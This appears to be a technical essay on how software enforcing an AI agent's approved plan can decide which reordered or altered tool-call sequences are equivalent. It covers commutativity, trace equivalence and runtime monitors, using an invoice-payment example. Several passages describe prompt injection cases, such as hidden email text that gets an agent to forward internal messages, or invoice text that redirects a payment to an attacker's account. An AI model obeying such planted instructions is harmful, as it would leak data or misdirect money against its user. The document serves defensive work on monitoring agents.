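# Deciding when two different agent action sequences should count as equivalent

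## Approved plans and the ways a run can depart from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. People often require an agent to follow a plan drawn up in advance, but it may take the steps in another order, look up something extra or use a different tool. The resulting actions can differ from the plan and still be equivalent to it, so software that enforces the plan needs a rule for telling harmless departures from harmful ones.

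An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs. Each call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the account and amount for a payment. Lookups are meant only to read information, while consequential calls change stored data or reach another party. The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of its tool calls, arguments and results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also includes messages between user and agent in the trace, but not the model's internal reasoning, so a monitor that reads the trace can check what the agent did but not why.

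An approved plan is the set of steps, and any ordering between them, that a user or a trusted planner accepted before the run. The enforcement layer is software between the agent and its tools that allows each call, blocks it or refers it to someone before it takes effect. Computer security has had such mechanisms, called reference monitors, since the 1970s. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a reference monitor for agents that suspends a proposed call, projects the state the system would be in afterwards and tests that state against a policy. If the test fails, the monitor discards the projection and returns feedback so that the agent can try another way.

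### Why a plan is worth checking

The main reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to the models, which enforce no security boundary inside a prompt.

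*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Newer models can do better. On a benchmark of recorded attacks, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 24% to 53% within 15 attempts for most models from other developers. But recorded attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. Anthropic also reports a test with an attacking program that had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, the program succeeded at least once in 31 of them, and in 18 with Anthropic's injection detectors on. Real attackers rarely get that much practice, but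 they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

A plan helps because the agent can make it before encountering an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan-then-execute pattern, in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then writing an email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can still change the body of the email, which the plan has to leave blank.

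An agent may not follow its plan. The system in *Soteria* (2026) formally verifies a plan before the run but still checks every proposed call, because the language model executing the plan may stray from it. A complete plan may also be hard to write because, as *ActGuard* (2026) points out, later actions depend on results that nobody has seen yet. *ActGuard* instead has the agent predict, at each step, which tools are plausible at the next one. The next audit uses this prediction as a reference, not as a list of permitted tools. This approach adapts more easily than a plan fixed at the outset, but it is weaker in that the agent predicts from a history that may already contain injected text.

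### An invoice and four runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to settle an invoice from a named vendor and approves this plan:

1. Read the invoice.
2. Look up the vendor.
3. Pay the vendor.
4. Mark the invoice paid in the ledger.
5. Email the vendor a receipt.

The payment needs the amount from step 1 and the account from step 2. It produces a payment number, which steps 4 and 5 need. The request already names the vendor, so the vendor lookup does not have to wait for the invoice. Now consider four runs that depart from the plan:

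- Swapped lookups: 2, 1, 3, 4, 5.
- Added balance check: 1, 2, look up the bank balance, 3, 4, 5.
- Chat instead of email: 1, 2, 3, 4, then a chat message to the vendor with the receipt.
- Early receipt: 1, 2, 5, 3, 4.

A sensible user would readily accept the swapped lookups, because neither uses the other's result and neither changes anything. Order can matter little even in longer work. When *From Plan to Action* (2026) reordered the phases of a coding agent's plan, the success rate went from 38.3% to 38%, although an average over many tasks can't establish that reordering is harmless in any given run. The user would very likely accept the balance check too, since it is a prudent step before paying.

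The early receipt is different because no payment number exists yet, so the agent must have left it out or made it up. If the payment then fails, the vendor holds a receipt for money that never moved. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent proposes to refund an order whose return status is still "not shipped", and a monitor blocks the refund until the goods have come back. The refund call is well formed and is wrong only because of the calls and results before it. The same is true of the receipt email.

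The chat message is the hard case because the vendor learns the payment number either way, but the user may have had a reason to specify email. The accounts department might file emails as evidence, or the chat channel might have other members who should not see the amount. The user might also have written "email" only because it was the first word that came to mind. Reasonable users could disagree about whether the chat message is equivalent, and neither the plan nor the trace contains the information needed to decide.

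Some defences try to sort these departures by kind. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) prompts a language model to distinguish harmlessly skipped steps, and read-only calls in the same domain as a planned one, from calls driven by an injection. *DRIFT* (2025) classes tools by whether they read, write or act on third parties, and uses a model to judge whether a departure has strayed significantly from the user's task. Either scheme would allow the balance check. The chat message is a consequential call, so an exception for read-only calls doesn't cover it, and the verdict depends on a guess about what the email was for.

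### False blocks and false passes

An enforcement layer can err by blocking a harmless departure from the plan (a false block) or by allowing a harmful one (a false pass).

The strictest rule, exact matching, allows a call only if it is the next one in the plan, so it stops all four runs. Stopping the early receipt is right, but the swapped lookups and the balance check are false blocks, and the chat message may be a third. Exact matching keeps false passes to a minimum by refusing every visible departure, but it also prevents harmless runs from finishing. How many it stops depends on the agent and its tools, and has to be measured by experiment. The same complaint comes up in the evaluation of agents. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores adherence to a plan separately from fulfilment of the goal, and cites evidence that matching against a reference sequence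 is too rigid and penalises valid runs.

Even a difference in spelling can cause a false block. In an example from *PlanGuard* (2026), the planner writes a date argument as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek". The system therefore approves exact matches immediately, blocks tools outside the plan, and sends any call that uses a planned tool with unexpected arguments to a language model, which judges whether the call fits the user's intent. This removes false blocks over trivial differences, but the language model also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which an injection may have influenced.

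Requiring the same tools in the same order still allows some false passes. The user approved the invoice plan before anyone had looked up the account, so the plan leaves the account number blank. *SPA* (2026) notes that a run can follow the intended sequence of actions perfectly and still send the money to a bank account chosen by an attacker. A rule that compares only tool names would pass that run.

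*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works through a case in which both errors occur in one run. A user approves a reply to an email, and the approval covers the next use of the sending tool, whatever the arguments. Before the reply is sent, an injected instruction causes the agent to send private data under that approval. This uses up the approval, so the monitor denies the user's own reply. If the user instead approves the exact text of the reply, the private data is not sent.

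Loosening a rule can also cause errors. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) counts a plan's structure as preserved when all its steps occur in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. This is reasonable for measuring how agents behave, which is its intended use. As an enforcement rule, it would accept the balance check, but it would also refuse the swapped lookups and accept a second payment to a stranger inserted after step 3. The same rule would therefore produce both a false block and a false pass, so choosing a rule isn't just a matter of deciding how strict to be.

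### Equivalence and refinement

An equivalence relation on runs is reflexive (every run relates to itself), symmetric (if *a* relates to *b*, then *b* relates to *a*), and transitive (if *a* relates to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* relates to *c*). It sorts runs into classes, and any run in a class can replace any other in that class.

A rule that treats runs as equivalent when they are "similar enough" is usually not transitive. Suppose two runs match when they differ by at most one added call. The planned run matches a run that adds a balance check, and that run matches one that adds a balance check and a further lookup, but the planned run does not match the run with both additions. A designer could restore transitivity by chaining matches together, but then a run with any number of added calls, including payments, could count as equivalent to the planned run.

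Unlike equivalence, refinement is not symmetric. A run refines a plan if it does only what the plan allows, even if the plan also allows other runs. Write *A(P)* for the set of runs that plan *P* allows, and *R* for the set of runs an agent might produce. The agent refines the plan if *R* ⊆ *A(P)*, and the two are equivalent only if *R* = *A(P)*. If the invoice plan leaves the order of the lookups open, an agent that always reads the invoice first refines it. But an agent that may use either order does not refine a plan that requires reading the invoice first.

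An enforcement layer usually needs the one-way relation. It must catch behavior the plan doesn't permit, but requiring equality would be pointless because no single run can exhibit everything a plan permits. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The translated program must behave as the source prescribes, and an agent's execution must likewise reflect what the user intended. Dongol's criterion is explicitly one-way. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if the reference agent already has every leak it has.

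A one-way test is weak because an agent that does nothing passes it. Dongol observes that a monitor which denies every call is trivially secure by this measure, so task completion needs a separate check. Stopping partway through a plan can also be worse than never starting it. An agent that pays the vendor and then halts has made no call outside the plan, but the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid and somebody may pay it again.

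Equivalence can still supply the allowed set, which would contain one approved sequence and every run equivalent to it. An observed run is then allowed if it is in the set. This works well for the swapped lookups. Whether a run with the balance check belongs in the set depends on what counts as an action. The check is an extra action if requests to the bank count, but not if only changes to stored data do.

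### Equivalent in what respect

A claim that two different runs are equivalent is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect. Which of the four invoice runs count as equivalent depends on the respect chosen.

| Run | Final state | What the vendor and the bank observe | What the user approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped lookups | Same | Same payment, same receipt | The same steps, with two lookups exchanged |
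| Added balance check | Same | One extra request to the bank | The planned steps and an unlisted lookup |
| Chat instead of email | A chat message exists and an email does not | The same news through another channel | A receipt, but by email |
| Early receipt | Nearly the same if the payment succeeds | A receipt before any payment | A receipt for a payment already made |

Comparing only end results ignores how the agent reached them. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In the first, the agent searches and reads files before it answers. In the second, it gives the identical answer without looking anything up, which breaks every procedural rule that the first run satisfies.

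A definition of equivalence also has to specify what others can observe, because an agent can be secure against one observer and not another. In Dongol's example of a user who approves the exact text of a reply, an injection might try to send a private value. The monitor allows that call only if the value equals the approved text. Whether or not it does, one message arrives with the same contents, so an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages learns nothing from the injection. But the message leaves one step earlier if the value matches the approved text, so an attacker who can time the steps learns that they matched.

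Runs can also differ in authority while matching in everything else. Qu and colleagues require every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and data passed into a tool call to respect limits on provenance, the record of where a value came from. Suppose the agent takes the account number from the invoice instead of the vendor record. If the two numbers match, the payment is the same, but a forged invoice would have sent the money elsewhere.

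The same run can also be acceptable in one respect and not in another. In another of Dongol's cases, a user lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that instructs the agent to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the agent complies. This is acceptable by Dongol's criterion because the attacker could have learned exactly as much by asking for a meeting, but the user had authorised the agent to send her calendar only in reply to meeting requests.

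## When two tool calls can be swapped

Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, as with the swapped lookups in the invoice example. Whether two particular calls commute can depend on their arguments, the data they start from and even the results they return.

### What commuting requires

A tool call starts from some state of the outside world, returns a result and leaves a new state. Write *a*(*s*) for the state that call *a* leaves when it starts from state *s*. Calls *a* and *b* commute at *s* if:

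- *a* returns the same result from *s* as from *b*(*s*), that is, whether or not *b* has already run;
- *b* returns the same result from *s* as from *a*(*s*);
- *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*b*(*s*)), so both orders end in the same state.

They commute without qualification if all this holds for every starting state.

The definition applies to calls whose arguments are already known. In the invoice plan, the payment and the receipt email act on different systems, so they would commute if their arguments were already filled in. But the agent can't send the receipt first, because the receipt needs the payment number. A safe swap therefore also requires that neither call's arguments come from the other's result.

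Two tool calls can be swapped if neither writes data that the other reads or writes, because running one first then leaves the other's data unchanged. Two lookups can always be swapped because neither writes anything.

The test is too strict. Suppose a counter is at 5 and two calls each add 1. Both read and write the counter, so they fail the test, yet either order leaves it at 7. The calls can be swapped if each returns only an acknowledgement. If each returns the new total, the first call gets 6 and the second gets 7, so swapping them changes both results.

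One call must also finish before the other starts, because calls that commute when run one after the other can still give a different result when they overlap. *Reduction* (Lipton, 1975) gives the example of two processes that each add 1 to a variable that starts at 0. If both read the 0 before either writes, the variable ends at 1 instead of 2.

### Swaps that depend on the state

Two withdrawals from a bank account, one of 600 and one of 500, commute from some balances and not from others:

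| Starting balance | 600 first | 500 first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Both succeed, leaving 900 | Both succeed, leaving 900 |
| 1,000 | 600 succeeds, 500 fails, leaving 400 | 500 succeeds, 600 fails, leaving 500 |

Suppose an agent makes two withdrawals, of 500 and 600, from the same account. If the balance is at least 1,100, both succeed in either order. If it is below 600, the larger one fails in either order. The order matters only when the balance is at least 600 but below 1,100, because the account can then cover either withdrawal but not both.

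Weihl (1988), in *Commutativity-Based Concurrency Control for Abstract Data Types*, handles such cases by making the result part of the operation. A withdrawal of 600 that succeeds and a withdrawal of 600 that fails count as two different operations, each possible only from certain balances. Weihl then defines two kinds of commuting:

- Two operations commute forward if, from any state where each is possible on its own, they can run one after the other in either order and reach the same final state.
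- Two operations commute backward if, from any state, one order is possible exactly when the other is, and both reach the same final state.

Two successful withdrawals totaling 1,100 do not commute forward, because a balance of 1,000 covers either one alone but not both. They do commute backward, because both orders need a balance of at least 1,100. A deposit and a successful withdrawal commute forward, because adding money never prevents a withdrawal that was already possible. They do not commute backward, because an agent with a balance of 200 can deposit 500 and then withdraw 600, but cannot withdraw the 600 first.

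An enforcement layer can sometimes tell from a trace that two calls could have been swapped, even if it couldn't tell before the run. If it doesn't know the balance in advance, it can't assume that the two withdrawals are interchangeable. But if the trace shows that one succeeded straight after the other, the balance must have been at least 1,100, so the opposite order would have worked too.

Weihl needed both definitions because databases differ in how they cancel unfinished work. A database that keeps each transaction's changes in a private list until the transaction is final needs forward commuting. One that changes the data immediately and keeps a log to undo the changes needs backward commuting. Most agent tools change live data immediately, so they are usually closer to the second kind, although many have no undo log.

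The final state matters even when both calls succeed in either order. In another of Weihl's examples, two transactions each add an item to a queue. Both additions succeed in either order, but swapping them changes the order in which the items later come off the queue.

Weihl's approach permits more swaps than comparing reads and writes, but someone has to specify how each operation behaves. That is easy for a bank account with deposits, withdrawals and a balance lookup, but much harder for a commercial service with dozens of calls and undocumented side effects.

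### Swaps that work in one direction

A deposit and a withdrawal can be swapped safely in one direction only. A withdrawal that succeeded before a deposit would also have succeeded after it, but a withdrawal that followed a deposit may have needed the deposited money.

Lipton defined such one-way swaps for programs that run in parallel. A step is a right mover if, whenever a step from another process comes immediately after it, the two can run in the opposite order and leave every variable with the same value. A left mover can likewise move ahead of a step from another process that comes immediately before it. Roughly, steps that seize a resource are right movers and steps that release one are left movers, because seizing a resource later or releasing it sooner can't prevent another process from proceeding.

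Lipton used movers to show when a group of steps can count as one. The group may contain any number of right movers, then one step of any kind, then any number of left movers, provided that every step after the first can always run. Suppose a process locks a ledger entry, changes it and unlocks it. Another process's step between the lock and the change can move to before the lock, and one between the change and the unlock can move to after the unlock. The three steps are then consecutive, and the final state is the same. A checker could treat them as a single step and ignore what other agents did in between.

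Agent tools complicate this because they return errors. In Lipton's model, a process that can't get a resource waits, and the record contains only steps that ran. A bank immediately refuses a withdrawal that the account can't cover. If one agent's withdrawal is moved after another agent's refused withdrawal, the refused one might succeed, and the second agent might then act differently. For the same reason, a deposit is a left mover relative to successful withdrawals but not relative to refused ones.

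### Five properties of tool calls

Database theory usually assumes that the system can determine what each operation did, but an agent that calls somebody else's service may not be able to. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, therefore use what they call an effect history, which distinguishes the effects that occurred in the world from what the agent's software observed of them. Each attempt at an operation may or may not produce an effect, and the software may observe its outcome as confirmed, failed or unknown.

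Two runs can have identical traces and different effects. In one example, an agent pays an invoice and the payment goes through, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent tries again and pays twice. If the first payment had failed silently, the invoice would have been paid only once, but the trace would still show one call of unknown outcome and one confirmed payment.

The history also records which effects depended on earlier ones, whether a later action such as a refund cancelled an effect, and whether the whole task was completed or abandoned. Trofimov and Novikov count an execution as safe if the effects that survive are consistent with that outcome. They describe operations by five properties:

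| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Does repeating the call leave things as they were after the first time? | Deleting the same record twice |
| Invertibility | Can a later call undo it? | A refundable booking |
| Timing and control of effects | When does the effect reach the outside world, and can the software delay it? | An offer letter that waits for approval |
| Determinism | Does the same call from the same state always have the same effect? | A fixed calculation, unlike a tool that runs a language model |
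| Commutativity | Does its order relative to another call matter? | Two increments of a counter |

Trofimov and Novikov use two examples to distinguish idempotence from commutativity, which are easy to confuse. An increment commutes but is not idempotent, since adding 1 twice to a counter at 5 gives 7 instead of 6. Deleting a record is idempotent but does not commute with creating the same record, since deleting and then creating it leaves a record, while the opposite order leaves none.

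These examples are shorthand, because commuting is a property of a pair of calls. Increments commute with each other but not with a lookup of the counter. A delete does not commute with the creation of the same record, but deletes do commute with each other in Weihl's model of a set. A label on a single tool can mark it as idempotent, but a label that marks it as commuting must also name the other call. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that commutativity should be declared with the shared resource, and note that the standard annotations for agent tools have no field for it.

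Two calls can also commute even though making both is a mistake. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900 euro flight and a 700 euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, and the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

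The airline and the hotel keep separate records, so the bookings pass the read-and-write test, and together they exceed the budget in either order. But if the remaining budget counts as part of the state and the software refuses any booking that exceeds it, the bookings behave like withdrawals of 900 and 700 from a balance of 1,500, and whichever comes first prevents the other. The order also affects the loss, because an agent that books the hotel first can cancel it when it finds that the flight is too expensive, while one that books the flight first is left with the ticket.

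Checking prices before buying would avoid the problem. Trofimov and Novikov suggest read-only quotes, or holds that expire, so that the software can compare the total with the budget before any irreversible purchase. This adds lookups to the run but makes the irreversible calls safer.

### Lookups that change later choices

By the definition above, two lookups always commute. But when a language model runs the agent, swapping them may still change what it does next, because the results go into the model's context, the text from which it chooses its next call. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoAgent* that this text only grows, so a value stays there as a premise for later decisions even after the real value has changed.

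An ordinary program might store the invoice and the vendor record in two named variables, and the order in which it filled them wouldn't matter. In a model's context, the order is part of the text. If the context counts as part of the state, two lookups with different results never commute, because each order produces a different text. If the context doesn't count, the lookups commute, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will do the same thing next after either order.

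Suppose the invoice contains an injected instruction to skip the vendor lookup and pay an account printed at the bottom. An agent that reads the invoice first might follow the instruction. If it looks up the vendor first, it already has the correct account number when it reads the instruction, though it could still be misled. An enforcement layer can accept either order, but it still has to check the payment that follows.

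A related problem is that a value can change between the lookup and the call that relies on it. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads inventory, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it orders. By the time the order goes in, the issuer may have revoked the certificate even though the certificate file is unchanged. The paper defines a strict guarantee, under which every value the agent used must still be unchanged when the order takes effect, and a weaker one, under which inputs may have changed but the order must pass a fresh check against current data and policy. The weaker guarantee can establish that the order is acceptable now, but not that the agent would have chosen it from the new information.

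### Running calls early and accepting them in order

It is possible to change when calls run without changing the order in which the model receives their results. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, do this for coding agents, which often wait seconds or minutes for tests and other commands to finish. Their system works as follows:

1. A small model predicts the agent's next call. Another predicts the result, so that the system can go on to draft the call after that.
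2. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the workspace, while the system records which files it reads and what it changes.
3. When the agent's main model issues its own next call, the system checks that the prediction matches it, that everything the early run read is still current, that the recorded result is valid, and that its changes can still be applied.
4. If all four checks pass, the model receives the early result. Otherwise the system discards the copy and runs the call normally.

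In one sequence of six calls, the longest chain of dependencies was four calls long, based on which files each call read and wrote. Some predicted results go out of date, so the system has to check them before using them. In another case, the system checked a file's syntax early, the agent then edited the file, and the system rejected the early result because the file's version had changed.

Early execution made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 1.35 times as fast on 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On 18 longer tasks, agents progressed 1.27 times as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, agents solved 41.7% of tasks both with and without early execution.

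Yu and colleagues also audited 4,010 validation records and found no wrongly accepted result, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 0.075%. A clean audit can't show that the checks would catch an error, so the researchers planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after the early run had read it. The system accepted none of the affected results.

This is strong evidence that software can find safe reorderings when it can observe every file a call touches, but we can infer little from it about calls to outside services. The system runs a call in its normal place if it can't trace what the call depends on or if the call's effects are irreversible. In the invoice example, the payment would always run in its normal place, and the vendor lookup could run early only if the system could confirm afterwards that the record was unchanged.

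### Several agents on one live system

Conflicts are harder to avoid when several agents change the same live system. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a faulty update has left several services running a bad software image. Agent A lists the affected services and repairs them while agent B creates a test copy of one. B reads the bad image before A repairs that service, and A makes its list before B's copy exists, so the copy keeps the bad image. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the good image.

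The CoAgent system decides in advance which serial order the outcome should match, and lets the agents run at the same time. Each lookup returns the value appropriate to the agent's place in that order, as far as the system can determine it. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent earlier in the order changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, whose model judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. If writes land in the wrong order, the system undoes them, using an inverse that each tool prepares beforehand, and reapplies them. Calls with no inverse, such as payments, wait until every earlier agent has finished. In the example, the system notifies B that the image has changed, and B corrects the copy with one call.

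Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials of each:

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | The model misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |
| Locking data until an agent finishes | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Restarting an agent after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, and 1.83 times the token cost |

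Agents with no coordination passed only 13% of trials. CoAgent's approach is attractive because a model can recognise that a new line in a log file is irrelevant to its task, whereas a lock treats the line as a conflict. But the guarantee of a correct order depends on the model's judgement. An error in 5% of contested trials may be tolerable for repairs that an operator can redo, but not for payments. The experiment used a low-cost model and no attackers. A stronger model might do better, and injected text could make the judgement worse.

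*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead controls when effects become final. It groups related calls into a transaction, and an adapter around each tool declares what the call reads, what it may change and whether the change can be undone. Reversible calls run at once, and the system tries to undo them if the transaction fails. Emails and transfers wait, and the agent receives only a notice that the call is queued. Once the transaction is complete, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, then releases the waiting calls.

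In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. A method that tries to undo effects afterwards sent 400 of the invalid emails, because a sent email can't be undone. When 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly. Most alternatives managed 0% to 7%, but restoring saved checkpoints did about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30, so Atomix's clearer advantage is in holding back irreversible calls.

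The protection depends on accurate declarations. When adapters listed too few resources, 66 invariant violations occurred in 200 trials, and when they gave the wrong class of effect, 17 of 200 irreversible effects leaked. Listing too many resources only causes unnecessary waiting. Similarly, a checker that decides which calls can be swapped would wrongly allow some swaps if the lists were too short and wrongly block some if they were too long.

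Holding a call also delays its result. If Atomix queued the invoice payment, the agent would have no payment number for the ledger or the receipt, so those steps would have to go in a second transaction after the payment went through. The method suits the trip better because Atomix can run a custom check before it releases anything. With the flight held and its price known, that check could compare the total with the budget before the agent bought the ticket.

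Trofimov and Novikov rate CoAgent and Atomix as only partial protection when independent agents make calls that don't commute. Both systems rely on tool descriptions kept inside their own software, so another system that uses the same tools has to obtain or recreate those descriptions.

### Blocking on any change or only on one that matters

A consequential call often depends on only a few of the facts in a record. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to publish a data snapshot after reading that it passed validation. Before the agent acts, another program may update the snapshot's audit field, or a new test may mark the snapshot as failed. Both changes give the record a new version number, but only the second makes publication unsafe.

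The study compared three guards that check the data at the moment of the call. The first blocks the call if anything in the system has changed, the second if the record has a new version number, and the third only if a stated safety condition no longer holds. The first two resemble the read-and-write test, since they treat every relevant overlap as a conflict. The third tests how the change affects the decision, much as Weihl's definitions are based on what operations do.

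The researchers tried the guards on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation in a real database. In 1,600 cases for each guard, the change was harmless:

| Guard | Harmless cases blocked | Operations completed safely, out of all tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe write in these tests, while writing without any check was unsafe 45.5% of the time. The researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so the rates can't be used to predict how often a guard would block real work. The comparison shows that testing the condition can eliminate false blocks without adding false passes, if the condition is complete.

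The version guard also needs a reliable version number. When the agent's model was asked to supply the number it had read, the guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases, because small models sometimes wrote a different number that happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the number instead, the guard allowed no unsafe writes.

Agents also retried blocked actions less often when the explanation for the block was specific. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. Every retry in these tests would have been unsafe, so the guard still had to block the remaining attempts.

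The condition guard failed when its conditions were incomplete. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and the guard allowed all five. The version guard stopped three of them because they happened to change the record's version number. Neither guard stopped an agent from deleting a file just after another program added a reference to it, because the reference was stored in a different table.

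Searching for references before deleting a file worked when the reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding one at the same time, because the search could run before the new reference became visible. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first, and in another 100 trials no program deleted a file that was still in use.

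## Which reorderings of a whole plan are equivalent

Two neighbouring calls in an approved plan commute if swapping them leaves the outcome unchanged. Trace equivalence treats every sequence reachable through repeated swaps of this kind as equivalent to the original, which gives an enforcement layer an exact set of acceptable orders.

### Building the set of equivalent orders

The mathematicians Pierre Cartier and Dominique Foata introduced the idea in 1969 for a proof in combinatorics. In the 1970s the computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz applied it to programs whose parts run at the same time. Mathematicians call each class of equivalent sequences a trace, although in software a trace is usually the record of one run.

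A designer starts with an independence relation, the list of pairs of actions that may be swapped when they stand next to each other. Farzan and Mathur (2022), in *Coarser Equivalences for Concurrent Program Runs*, require this relation to be symmetric and irreflexive (no action is independent of itself). Trace equivalence is then the smallest equivalence relation for which

*w a b w′* ≡ *w b a w′*

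whenever *a* and *b* are independent. Here *w* and *w′* are whatever comes before and after the two actions. Any pair missing from the list is dependent.

In the invoice plan, the payment (step 3) depends on both lookups (steps 1 and 2), and the ledger entry (step 4) and the receipt (step 5) depend on the payment. Suppose the other six pairs are independent. Five steps can run in 120 orders, and four of them are equivalent to the approved plan:

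- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- 2, 1, 3, 4, 5
- 1, 2, 3, 5, 4
- 2, 1, 3, 5, 4

Reading the invoice and updating the ledger are also independent, but their order never changes in these sequences because the payment always comes between them.

The relation also groups the other 116 orders into classes. Steps on the same side of the payment can change places, so which steps come before the payment determines the class. There are 16 classes in all, ranging in size from 4 orders to 24. The early receipt from the invoice example (1, 2, 5, 3, 4) is in a class of six, in which both lookups and the receipt come before the payment.

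A fixed list can't express a swap that is safe only sometimes. For example, two withdrawals from one account have to count as dependent, even though the balance usually covers both. Farzan and Mathur mention variants of the theory in which independence depends on the current state. These variants would allow more swaps, but whoever approves a plan may not know what state each call will run in.

### Comparing a run with the plan

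An enforcement layer can represent all the acceptable orders without generating each one. It draws an arrow from each call in the approved sequence to every later call that depends on it. If arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, it also adds one from A to C. The result is a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of calls and leaves the rest open. Mazurkiewicz proved that the orderings of these calls that respect every arrow are exactly the sequences equivalent to the approved one.

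In the invoice plan, the direct arrows run from 1 to 3, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 3 to 5. If a plan contains the same call twice, the software labels them first and second and keeps them in that order.

Another method compares the two sequences one dependent pair of calls at a time. The software first checks that both sequences contain the same calls, each the same number of times. For each dependent pair, it then keeps only the calls in that pair and compares the two shortened sequences. The original sequences are equivalent if the shortened ones match for every pair.

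| Dependent pair | Approved plan | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | Early receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and payment | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Vendor lookup and payment | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Payment and ledger | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Payment and receipt | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The last row shows why the early receipt fails, so the enforcement layer can tell the agent that the receipt must follow the payment.

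The software can also rewrite both sequences in a standard form and check whether the results are identical. In Foata's version, the first group contains every call that depends on nothing earlier, the second contains every call that depends only on the first group, and so on. All four acceptable orders of the invoice plan become {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5}, while the sequence with the early receipt becomes {1, 2, 5}, {3}, {4}. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, uses a similar method. A writer can add a dot below a letter and an accent above it in either order, so software sorts the marks before comparing two texts.

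Farzan and Mathur (2026) note in *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring* that software can compare two runs in this way in time proportional to their length. But the runs must contain the same calls. A run with an added balance check fails the first step of the comparison, so accepting it requires another rule about which calls to ignore.

### Adding a policy about order

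A user may care about an order that the data don't require. Suppose the accounts department wants the ledger updated before any receipt goes out, so that anyone who answers a vendor's question can see the payment. Of the four equivalent orders, two satisfy this policy: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5.

A designer can enforce the policy by marking the ledger update and the receipt as dependent, which shrinks the class to those two orders. Alternatively, the designer can leave the relation unchanged and test each run against the policy separately. Each run needs its own test because two of the four equivalent sequences violate the policy, even though the approved one satisfies it.

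### Checking one order on behalf of many

The same problem arises on a larger scale in model checkers, which are programs that search the possible runs of another program for violations of a stated property. Ten independent steps can run in 3,628,800 orders, and checking each one would mostly repeat the same work. Partial-order reduction avoids this by exploring one order from each equivalence class.

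One version uses ample sets. At each point in a run several steps may be possible, and the model checker explores only a subset of them, the ample set. The subset has to meet four conditions:

1. It contains at least one step if any step is possible.
2. No step outside it that depends on a step inside it can run until a step inside it has run.
3. If it leaves out a possible step, every step inside it must be invisible, meaning that the step can't change the truth of anything the property mentions.
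4. The model checker can't go round a loop forever while leaving out the same possible step.

The first two conditions are enough to find deadlocks, where a program gets stuck. Checking properties about the order of events also requires the other two.

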